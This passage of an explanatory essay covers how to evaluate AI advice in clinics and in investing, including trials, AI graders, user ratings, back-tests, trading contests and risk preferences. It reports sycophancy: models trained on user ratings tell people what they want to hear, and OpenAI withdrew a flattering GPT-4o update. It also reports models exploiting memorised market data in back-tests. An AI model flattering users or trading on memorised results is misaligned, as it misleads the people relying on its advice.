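The effect on patients was much less clear. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%), but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in failures to a small increase.

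Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, but the design suggests a likely reason. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted model lets every clinic and every clinical officer have their own failure rate, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. If the tool's patients were concentrated in clinics where failures are common, the tool could look worse overall while helping everywhere. Two invented clinics show how:

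| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics together | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The trial's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. However, the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

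The adjusted figure is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. It is easy to misreport. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but the trial counted more failures with the tool than without it.

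### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

One explanation is that the trial was too small to detect any realistic effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as planned, and the expected halving was optimistic. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as the 2025 ratings suggest, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. If this explanation is right, the trial provides little evidence either way about whether process quality matters.

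Fourteen days may also have been too short, since some benefits, such as treating high blood pressure, take years to appear.

Another explanation is that clinicians ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the 2025 study Penda coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Before the coaching, the tool's effect on treatment errors was 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Afterwards, the share of visits left with a red alert fell to about 20%, compared with 40%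 in the other group, and the effect on treatment errors rose to 12.7%.

The most important explanation for evaluators is that expert ratings of notes may be a poor guide to the quality of care. Some of the trial's other measures support this. The tool had no detectable effect on whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or on the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

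Stronger evidence comes from two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where reviewers with different information judged the same care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a care plan, read feedback from a large language model (LLM), and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes rated the assisted plans more highly. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Neither group knew which plans had been written with the model's help. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in detection of the conditions they covered.

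The reviewers who knew more about the patients were less impressed by the advice. The Nigerian health workers also had trouble telling good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues found that the workers followed recommendations that matched the on-site physician's decision only slightly more often than those that did not.

The Kenyan trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may be true. The Nigerian study is small, but it shows that someone reading the notes can see an improvement that a physician in the room does not. Evaluators who rely on written records should have someone who has met the patients check some of the cases.

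### Agreement with guidelines

Scoring against a guideline replaces the reviewer's opinion with a published recommendation. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, took its recommendations from 436 entries in *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors. An AI model converted each entry into structured criteria and decision trees, then wrote patient cases to fit them. For example, a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs an electric shock if unstable, but drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots if stable, so each branch gives a case with a different right answer.

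The main test has 3,200 cases. A plan scores 4 if it follows the guideline or makes an equally good choice, 3 if it is safe but less than ideal, 2 if it has a clinically significant flaw without an immediate risk of severe harm, and 1 if it is dangerous. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored a 4 on 71.6% of cases and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on 83.1%. When given the relevant extract from the guideline, the newer model scored a 4 on 96.2%.

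Scoring advice against published guidelines is easy to repeat and makes the standard explicit, but guidelines vary by place and date. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote pairs of cases on which American and international guidance differ, and the models scored 11.1 percentage points lower on average on the international versions. Giving the models out-of-date guidelines also lowered their scores against the current ones. Evaluators who score with an out-of-date edition can likewise mark correct advice as wrong.

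Guidelines are also written for typical patients. Good advice for someone with several illnesses may depart from the guideline for each illness, just as the house buyer needs different advice from most savers. An adviser scored on agreement with guidelines then loses points for tailoring its advice to the patient.

### Long lists of tests

A rubric built from a guideline usually lists what a good plan should contain. An adviser loses points for omissions but few or none for unnecessary tests, so the safest way to score well is to recommend everything.

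Doctors spread tests over several visits, skip those that are unlikely to find anything, and write short notes. Nine primary care physicians who wrote plans for 200 of the *BMJ Best Practice* cases scored a 4 on 50.5% of them. After they saw an AI model's recommendation and revised their plans, the figure rose to 70.0%. Bergamaschi and colleagues caution that the increase may partly reflect more thorough writing. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist care, outside these physicians' usual work, and no comparison group revised its plans without the AI's help.

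Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' own, according to a study by Aran and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, summarised by Xi (2026) in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared LLMs with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needs a clinic visit, found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

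Higher spending doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because some of the extra tests may find disease, but extra tests also cause false alarms. If a healthy patient has ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A rubric that counts only omissions would not penalize the plan for these tests.

One remedy is to score the two kinds of mistake separately, as *Sense and Sensitivity* does with its measures of inappropriate care and unnecessary escalation. In its plots, physicians do well on both measures, while most models have higher rates of unnecessary escalation. A single completeness score would hide that difference.

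### AI graders

An *AI grader* is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human expert. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare each plan with the guideline's criteria, write a short explanation and then give a score from 1 to 4. It gave the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 plans.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the 200 plans were the ones the researchers had used to tune the grader's instructions. The physicians had also rated only one of the plans as dangerous. A grader that never gave the lowest score could therefore have matched the physicians on the other 199, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the grader catches dangerous advice. Gemini models also wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, so they may all miss the same problems.

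Korom and colleagues compared AI graders with physicians on real care. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 the same instructions as the physician raters. On history-taking, where they report the figures most fully, each model agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. Yet the models mostly found a larger benefit from AI Consult:

| Type of error | Reduction, rated by physicians | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by o3 |
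|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

For treatment errors, the 95% interval from GPT-4.1's ratings was 19.4% to 23.7%, entirely above the physicians' interval of 6.8% to 18.3%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians with AI Consult had revised their notes until they passed one language model's review, and another language model then graded those notes.

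An AI grader can agree with physicians on nine visits in ten and still show a benefit that doesn't exist, if most of its disagreements favour the group with the tool. Evaluators should therefore have physicians rate a random sample of visits from each group, and check whether the AI grader's ratings favour one group more than the physicians' ratings do. They can then measure that bias, subtract it, and still use the AI grader on tens of thousands of visits.

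### What users rate highly

User ratings cost even less to collect, and users know things reviewers don't, such as what they wanted and whether they understood the advice. But users usually rate advice before they know the result, and they seldom know what a better adviser would have said.

In the Kenyan trial, experts thought the notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, but the 826 patients who rated their visit gave a median of 4 out of 5 in both groups. The patients never saw the tool and had no way to judge the plans. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that judged itself by how many patients went elsewhere would look better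 if it overprescribed.

Clinicians who use an AI system can rate it as generously as other users do. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said that it improved the care they gave. In Nigeria, health workers reported high satisfaction with the model's recommendations, while the physicians on site saw little or no improvement.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) took 50 requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and compared the top-voted reply and another highly rated one with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in fields such as teaching, human resources and counselling, and did not know who had written each reply. They ranked both models above the Reddit replies, by a wider margin when asked which advice would do more good in the long run. GPT-4o got better ratings than the newer GPT-5 on almost every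 quality, though raters thought GPT-5 was slightly less eager to please.

Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but acknowledge that they may not strictly be experts. Nobody followed the advice, so the ratings of its long-term benefit are predictions.

A second experiment suggests that presentation accounts for some of the preference. An AI model revised the top Reddit replies, with instructions to keep the original message. When it looked for gaps and filled them itself, the average reply grew from 113 words to 317, and raters ranked these replies first overall, ahead of GPT-4o's own replies, which had also been revised. When it made only the changes that raters in the first experiment had asked for, the replies averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer replies may have contained better advice, but raters could also have been responding to length and polish.

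User ratings can also reward *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Kumar and colleagues note that models trained on human ratings often acquire this habit because raters prefer answers that match their own views. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sycophantic answers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, with 1,604 participants who considered or discussed personal conflicts. Participants rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The answers also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

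The same can happen with money. Suppose the saver is inclined to leave the £20,000 in a current account, and a chatbot agrees that this is sensible. The saver is pleased and gives it five stars. But the advice changes nothing, while a chatbot that argued for the deposit could have earned the saver £600.

Training on user ratings can make a model more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the update after users in a small trial liked it, even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

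User ratings are more useful when users are asked questions they can answer, such as whether the advice was clear or overlooked something about their situation. An evaluator can test for sycophancy separately by giving a chatbot two versions of a saver's question. The saver's finances and attitude to risk stay the same, but the saver leans towards a fund in one version and a deposit in the other. If the recommendation changes to match, the chatbot is following the saver's opinion.

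## Judging advice by its results

High ratings from experts don't guarantee good results for users, so an evaluator can look instead at an adviser's *track record*, the list of its past recommendations and their results. Users want good results from advice, and results don't depend on anyone's idea of what good advice looks like. For example, ten years of picks that lost money would be strong evidence against an adviser.

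Investment advice is easier to judge by its track record than advice in most fields because prices are public, but returns vary so much that luck can hide the quality of the advice for decades.

### How long a record has to be

The saver's fund is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 20% in a year, so its average return is 5%, which is 2 points more than the 3% deposit. Its *standard deviation*, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 25 percentage points. If an evaluator averages n independent years, the typical error in that average, its *standard error*, is 25/√n points. By a common rule of thumb, a gap counts as real only if it is at least twice its standard error. A 2-point gap therefore needs a standard error of 1 point or less, which takes at least 25² = 625 years of results.

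| Years of results | Standard error (points) | Chance that the fund's average return is below the deposit's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 18% |
| 625 | 1.0 | 2% |

Even after 625 years, the measured gap would miss the evaluator's threshold about half the time. Reaching an 80% chance of passing would take about 1,260 years.

Advising more savers doesn't shorten the record needed to judge the advice, because everyone who buys the fund in the same year gets the same return. Recommending many different funds has limited benefit, because funds tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two funds is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would leave a yearly spread of about 18 percentage points, and the record would still have to run for more than 300 years.

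### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person making it could have known at the time. Examples are calling "buy the fund" bad advice because the fund fell, and praising a reckless tip because it made money.

Results give some information about an adviser's skill. Suppose that half of all advisers pick funds that gain in 50% of years, and the other half pick funds that gain in only 40%. After one losing year, the chance that an adviser is one of the better ones falls from 50% to about 45%. An evaluator who drops the adviser because of that year is overreacting, since the result justifies only a small loss of confidence.

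### How investment researchers score recommendations

Researchers start with a *benchmark*, the return the user could have earned without any skill. For shares this is usually the return on an index fund, which holds the whole market. An adviser whose picks gain 10% in a year when the index gains 15% has done badly, even though the users made money.

The *Sharpe ratio* takes account of how much risk the adviser took to earn a return:

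Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

With the deposit as the risk-free return, the saver's fund has a yearly Sharpe ratio of (5 − 3)/25 = 0.08. The record has to be (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years long, so a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years and a ratio of 1 needs four.

A high ratio can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Consider an investment that gains 5% in 19 years out of 20 and loses everything in the other. It loses 0.25% a year on average, but a ten-year record has a 60% chance of showing only 5% gains.

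*Alpha* is the part of a return that market movements don't explain. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, calculate it from this equation:

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

Here R is the return on the adviser's picks, R_f the risk-free return and R_m the market's return. *Beta* (β) measures how strongly the picks move with the market, and ε is what is left over as noise. Suppose the deposit pays 3% and the market gains 13%:

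| | Return | Beta | Return that beta explains | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 17% | 1.5 | 3 + 1.5 × 10 = 18% | −1 |
| Adviser B | 9% | 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8% | +1 |

Adviser A earned more, but only by taking more market risk. Most researchers also subtract the returns that come from favouring certain kinds of share, such as small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners. Neither alpha nor the Sharpe ratio adjusts for the user's own attitude to risk.

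Comparing many advisers makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. If a hundred advisers have no skill and each has a 5% chance of passing a test for skill, about five will pass. Someone who looks only at those five may think they are experts. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of advisers, so that each would pass only with a result that had at most a 0.05% chance of arising by luck.

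A related error is to test a strategy only on shares that are prominent today, which are the ones that did well. Wang (2026) reports in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that equal investments in 56 companies that are large today would have gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, gained 17.2%.

### Cowles and the stock analysts

Alfred Cowles, an American economist, ran one of the first large tests of professional investment advice, and published it as *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). He studied the record of 45 professional agencies:

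| Advisers | Recommendations | Period | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services | About 7,500 share picks | January 1928 to July 1932 | 1.43% a year worse than the average share |
| 20 fire insurance companies | The shares they bought | 1928 to 1931 | 1.20% a year worse than the average share |
| 24 financial publications | When to be in the market | January 1928 to June 1932 | 4% a year worse than random forecasts |

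Cowles also tested whether the best of the publications had shown skill. He generated 24 random records and compared them with the 24 real ones. The best real records were little, if at all, better than luck would produce, and some of the worst were worse than luck could easily explain.

He also examined 26 years of editorials by William Peter Hamilton, the editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. Half of Hamilton's 90 calls on changes in the market were right. Following his advice would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% for holding the market. But it would also have carried less risk, because it kept investors out of the market part of the time. When Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Alok Kumar re-examined the record in 1998, they found that the advice did well after adjusting for risk, with a high Sharpe ratio and a positive alpha.

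Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* describes Cowles's 1944 follow-up on the publications. More than half had closed, and the 11 survivors, with records of 10 to 15½ years, still showed no evidence of skill. Many of their forecasts were so vague that a reader could dispute how Cowles had scored them, and nobody can build a track record from advice that doesn't specify an action.

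Later researchers used the *event study*, which lines up many recommendations by the date analysts issued them. For each share, they subtract the benchmark's return from the share's return, then average the difference over the days before and after the advice. Someone who follows the advice usually misses the jump in price when it comes out, so only the later movement is useful to them. Kent Womack's 1996 study of large US brokerage firms found that shares with new buy recommendations then beat the benchmark by 2.4%, though the effect soon ended. Shares with new sell recommendations trailed by 9.1% over six months.

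These differences suggest that analysts have useful information, but trading on it is expensive. In 2001 Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy, Maureen McNichols and Brett Trueman tested a strategy of buying the shares that analysts rated highest and betting against those they rated lowest. With holdings updated daily, it earned more than 4% a year above the benchmark before trading costs, but after those costs the gain was not reliably above zero. *Professional Stock Analysts' Recommendations* (Walker and Hatfield, 1996) found that people who followed the picks printed in *USA Today* generally did worse than the benchmark even before costs, despite some evidence that the analysts could spot mispriced shares.

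### Back-tests and what the model remembers

A human investment adviser needs years to build a record. An AI system seems quicker to judge, because a researcher can replay old prices and news and ask what it would have bought. Such a *back-test* can cover decades in a few days.

A language model tested on past events may have read about their outcomes during training. A study cited in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-4o could recall closing values of the S&P 500 with an error below 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made far larger errors for later dates. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and their actual ranking was 0.69 for 2022.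 For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance.

Memory affects advice only if the model uses what it remembers, and the test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates remembering from using. Models often seem to do both. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents in one study fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) had models trade around 598 company earnings announcements. Of 34 versions, four had a statistically significant alpha before any correction for the number of tests, and in all four the model was given the company's name. But the survey describes a case in which hiding company names improved returns, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies interfered with its decisions.

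A test on past data can also let a rule act on news before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule could trade on evening news at that afternoon's closing price, and it appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When it could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

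Li and colleagues show how much a short back-test can overstate a strategy's returns. The developers of FinMem, an AI trading system, reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023, while the shares fell 20%. Li and colleagues reran the test and got gains of 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. They then tested FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024, including companies that had since left the stock market. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem.

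Neither system had a significant alpha in any setting. FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year in one setting, but an alpha at least that far from zero would arise by chance about a third of the time. The models may have memorized some of those years, which should have helped them, so the poor results are convincing.

### Tests on new and live markets

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing models only on dates after their training cutoff, as *StockBench* does, or by trading live. They can also hide the companies' identities, as a team at Tsinghua University did with Chinese shares.

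*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models live on US shares and on Polymarket, a site for betting on events. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models 20 large US shares to trade. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) summarises the Tsinghua results. *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers Rallies Arena, a contest with virtual money.

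| Test | Period | Benchmark | Models' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 50 trading days, August to October 2025 | No index | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Same 50 days | No index | −57.6% to +20.5% |
| StockBench | 82 trading days, March to June 2025 | +0.4% (holding all 20 shares) | −2.8% to +2.5% |
| Rallies Arena | Six months to August 2026 | About +13% (S&P 500) | −28% to +77.8% |
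| Tsinghua, Chinese shares | January 2024 to April 2026 | +36.9% (CSI 300 index) | −24.2% to +85.3% |

In *Alpha Arena*, run by the research lab Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money and no human intervention (*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, 2026). The first season lasted about 17 days in late 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and GPT-5 came last with a loss of about 63%.

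A Qwen model also had the 85.3% gain in the Tsinghua test, but Qwen came last in Rallies Arena. The versions and markets differed, but rankings would also vary like this if luck decided much of the order. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares in LiveTradeBench but lost 34% on Polymarket. In StockBench, eight of the 13 models beat the benchmark over the main period. But when StockBench compared a falling market with a rising one, every model trailed the benchmark in the falling market and beat it in the rising one, and one model went from last place to first. Neither LiveTradeBench nor StockBench included trading costs.

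Wang's study, from November 2026, is the most informative of these tests because it separates skill from exposure to the market. Six small and mid-size models traded 56 large US companies in three periods. The returns below are from runs that hid names and dates:

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range of the six models' average returns | A simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, rising | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
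| 2022, falling | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

A leaderboard for 2022 would have shown all six models beating the market, mainly because they kept more than half of their money out of shares. Holding so little in shares reduced their returns in 2026. Across 91 runs, including some in which the models could see the names, no alpha was statistically significant. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

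Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so one run isn't enough to rank most of these models. The standard error of alpha was also large, at 7.2 points for one run of about a year. At that level of noise, a true alpha of 2 points a year would take about 52 years to reach twice its standard error.

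To get more from the same data, Wang scored 9,101 individual purchases and sales. He compared each with the same trade in a random share from the same industry on the same day, which removes most of the effect of market movements. A model with no skill would average the 50th percentile of these random trades, and the models averaged the 54th. They favoured shares with good news, but two of them earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or gave them another company's. Stronger models might do better, but they would need to pass the same tests.

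### The portfolio that ChatGPT picked

In 2023 the comparison website Finder launched a portfolio of 38 shares chosen by ChatGPT. According to Katanich's Euronews article *Personal finance and AI*, it was up nearly 55% after two and a half years, more than 18 percentage points ahead of the average of the UK's ten most popular funds. ChatGPT made its first picks before anyone knew the results, so it could not have remembered how those shares performed. The test also ran longer than any of the live contests above.

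The lead is nearly 6 points a year. Suppose a portfolio of 38 shares typically finishes 10 points above or below such funds in a year by luck alone. After two and a half years, the standard error of the average yearly lead would be 6.3 points, which is larger than the lead itself. The portfolio would need to keep the same lead for more than a decade to make luck an unlikely explanation. Popular funds are also a weak benchmark. If the portfolio held more technology shares than the funds did, for example, part of its lead would come from that exposure. Newspapers are also more likely to report on a ChatGPT portfolio that wins than on one that loses.

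The portfolio is evidence that ChatGPT's picks were not disastrous in a period when shares rose. It is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT can pick shares better than an index fund, and it doesn't test whether ChatGPT would have recommended the deposit to a house buyer.

### Which advice a track record can rank

To distinguish an adviser's edge from luck, an evaluator needs (2 × spread / edge)² independent results, where the edge is the average advantage of the advice and the spread is the standard deviation of that advantage across results. Suppose an adviser recommends shares that beat others in the same industry by an average of 0.2 points over five days, with a spread of 4 points. The evaluator needs 1,600 independent picks, which takes about three years at ten a week.

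The recommendations have to be independent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which AI agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days. The agents all ran on the same model and traded the same tokens in the same three weeks, so their results largely reflect one market episode rather than thousands of separate records.

The adviser also has to stay the same, but an AI product is likely to change over three years. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which compared combinations of models and trading software in live trading, found that the software around the model affected the results more than the model did. A track record therefore applies to the complete system, including its instructions and tools, and updating any part can make the old results a poor guide. If the developer back-tests the new version on the old dates, the memory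 problem returns.

Track records work best for advisers that make many similar recommendations with quick, measurable results. Most personal advice is harder to judge this way, because people decide whether to buy a house or change careers only a few times in a lifetime, their circumstances differ, and there is no record of what the other choice would have brought. Pooling many users helps only if the evaluator can compare them with similar people who did not get the advice, and even then the comparison may need a huge number of people, as in Mateen's estimate for the Kenyan clinics.

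## Risk tolerance and the user's own values

A track record measures how much money an adviser's picks made, but not how much the risk mattered to the person who took it. Some savers would give up the extra £400 a fund earns on average to avoid a chance of losing £4,000. An evaluator therefore has to work out what each option is worth to the person who asked.

### What a gamble is worth to a cautious saver

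Economists usually describe a cautious saver with a utility that rises more slowly as the money grows. A common choice is the logarithm, with which every doubling adds the same utility, so going from £10,000 to £20,000 adds as much as going from £20,000 to £40,000. The natural logarithm is 10.166 for 26,000 and 9.680 for 16,000, so the fund's average utility is 9.923. The deposit's £20,600 has a utility of 9.933, so this saver should choose the deposit.

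An evaluator can turn these utilities back into pounds. A guaranteed £20,396 also has a utility of 9.923, so that sum is the fund's certainty equivalent for this saver. If u is the user's utility function and u⁻¹ converts utility back into money, then:

certainty equivalent = u⁻¹(average of u(result))

The fund is therefore worth £204 less than the deposit to the saver with logarithmic utility.

People are *risk-averse* if their certainty equivalent for a gamble is below its average result, and *risk-neutral* if the two are equal. The gap, £604 here, is the most the user would pay to remove the risk. Economists often measure risk aversion by the number γ (gamma) in the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is an amount in pounds. At γ = 0, utility is simply x, and at γ = 1, economists use ln(x) instead of the formula.

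| Risk aversion (γ) | Fund's certainty equivalent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £21,000 | Fund |
| 0.5 | £20,698 | Fund |
| 1 (logarithm) | £20,396 | Deposit |
| 2 | £19,810 | Deposit |
| 3 | £19,271 | Deposit |

The better choice changes when the saver's risk aversion, γ, is about 0.66. At a γ of 2, the fund is worth less to the saver than the original £20,000, so they would do better to leave the money idle than to buy the fund.

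Because certainty equivalents are in pounds, an evaluator can average them over people who feel differently about risk. Suppose half of the savers who ask a chatbot are risk-neutral and half have logarithmic utility. Recommending the fund to everyone is worth an average of £20,698 per person, compared with £20,600 for the deposit. As with the house buyers, the chatbot does better if it asks first, in this case about risk tolerance, which raises the average to £20,800.

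### Willingness and ability to take risk

*Risk tolerance* is how much risk a user is willing to take, and *risk capacity* is how much loss the user can afford. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) draws the same distinction. The two can conflict. The house buyer is risk-neutral and willing to gamble, but a bad year would cost them a £3,000 penalty on top of the loss.

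Now suppose that the saver with logarithmic utility has another £80,000 in safe savings. The fund would leave them with either £106,000 or £96,000 in total, which is worth the same to them as a certain £100,876, while the deposit would leave £100,600. The fund is now the better choice, although the saver's utility function has not changed. To choose between the two, an adviser needs to know a client's other savings as well as how they feel about risk.

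Since 2018 the EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, has required firms that give personal investment advice to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including capacity to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). The firm may recommend only what is suitable given those facts, and must give an ordinary client a written statement of how the advice fits. A firm that cannot get the information may not make a recommendation.

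These rules are a test of process quality. If a firm tells the house buyer to put everything in the fund, the advice is unsuitable even if the fund then gains 30%. Suitability is also a minimum standard, so several recommendations can pass for the same client. A certainty equivalent can show which of them is worth most to that client.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

The saver with logarithmic utility should buy the fund only if its chance of a gain is above 52%, compared with 46% for the risk-neutral saver and 58% for the house buyer. For a yes/no choice, this threshold is all an evaluator needs to know about the user's values.

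Doctors use the same idea in the *treatment threshold*, the chance of disease above which a patient would want treatment. A patient with a 10% threshold is undecided about treatment when the chance of disease is 10%. Among people with that chance, nine are healthy for every one who is ill, so the patient thinks leaving an ill person untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one.

In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used this trade-off to define a score called *net benefit*:

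net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

n is the number of patients and p is the threshold. True positives are ill patients whom the adviser recommends for treatment, and false positives are healthy patients whom it recommends for treatment. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that an adviser recommends treatment for 80 of them and for 200 healthy people. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 80/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.058. This is the same net benefit as treating 58 ill patients per 1,000 and no healthy ones. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) = 0, the same as treating nobody.

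A *decision curve* plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. The table below gives four points on the curve for this adviser (A) and for a less selective one (B). B finds 95 of the ill patients but also recommends treatment for 400 healthy people.

| | Threshold 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.082 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.500 |
| Adviser A | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.030 | −0.053 |
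| Adviser B | 0.087 | 0.051 | −0.005 | −0.172 |

Adviser B is better for patients who fear the disease much more than the treatment, and A is better for patients with thresholds from about 7% to 29%. Patients with higher thresholds do better by refusing treatment than by following either adviser. Ranking the advisers by a single accuracy figure would put one above the other for every patient.

Net benefit counts every ill patient who gets treatment as an equal success, including those who would have recovered anyway. It therefore measures how well an adviser identifies ill people, and is a good guide to the value of the advice only if the treatment works about equally well for all of them.

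### How chatbots use a client's details

Auditors who don't know any real client's utility can instead describe many clients to a chatbot and see how the advice changes with the details. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 language models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles. The profiles differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The models generally gave suitable advice, and larger models responded more to the client's details than smaller ones. Some results suggested a bias towards the client's home market, but the researchers found no evidence of gender discrimination. The recommended portfolios would have done about as well in the past as professionally managed ones, although the models may have remembered which investments had done well.

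That list of traits doesn't include age, income or when the client will need the money, so the audit couldn't have caught a chatbot that recommended the fund to house buyers. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested more of what suitability rules require. They made up 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other traits varied almost independently, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client's traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction.

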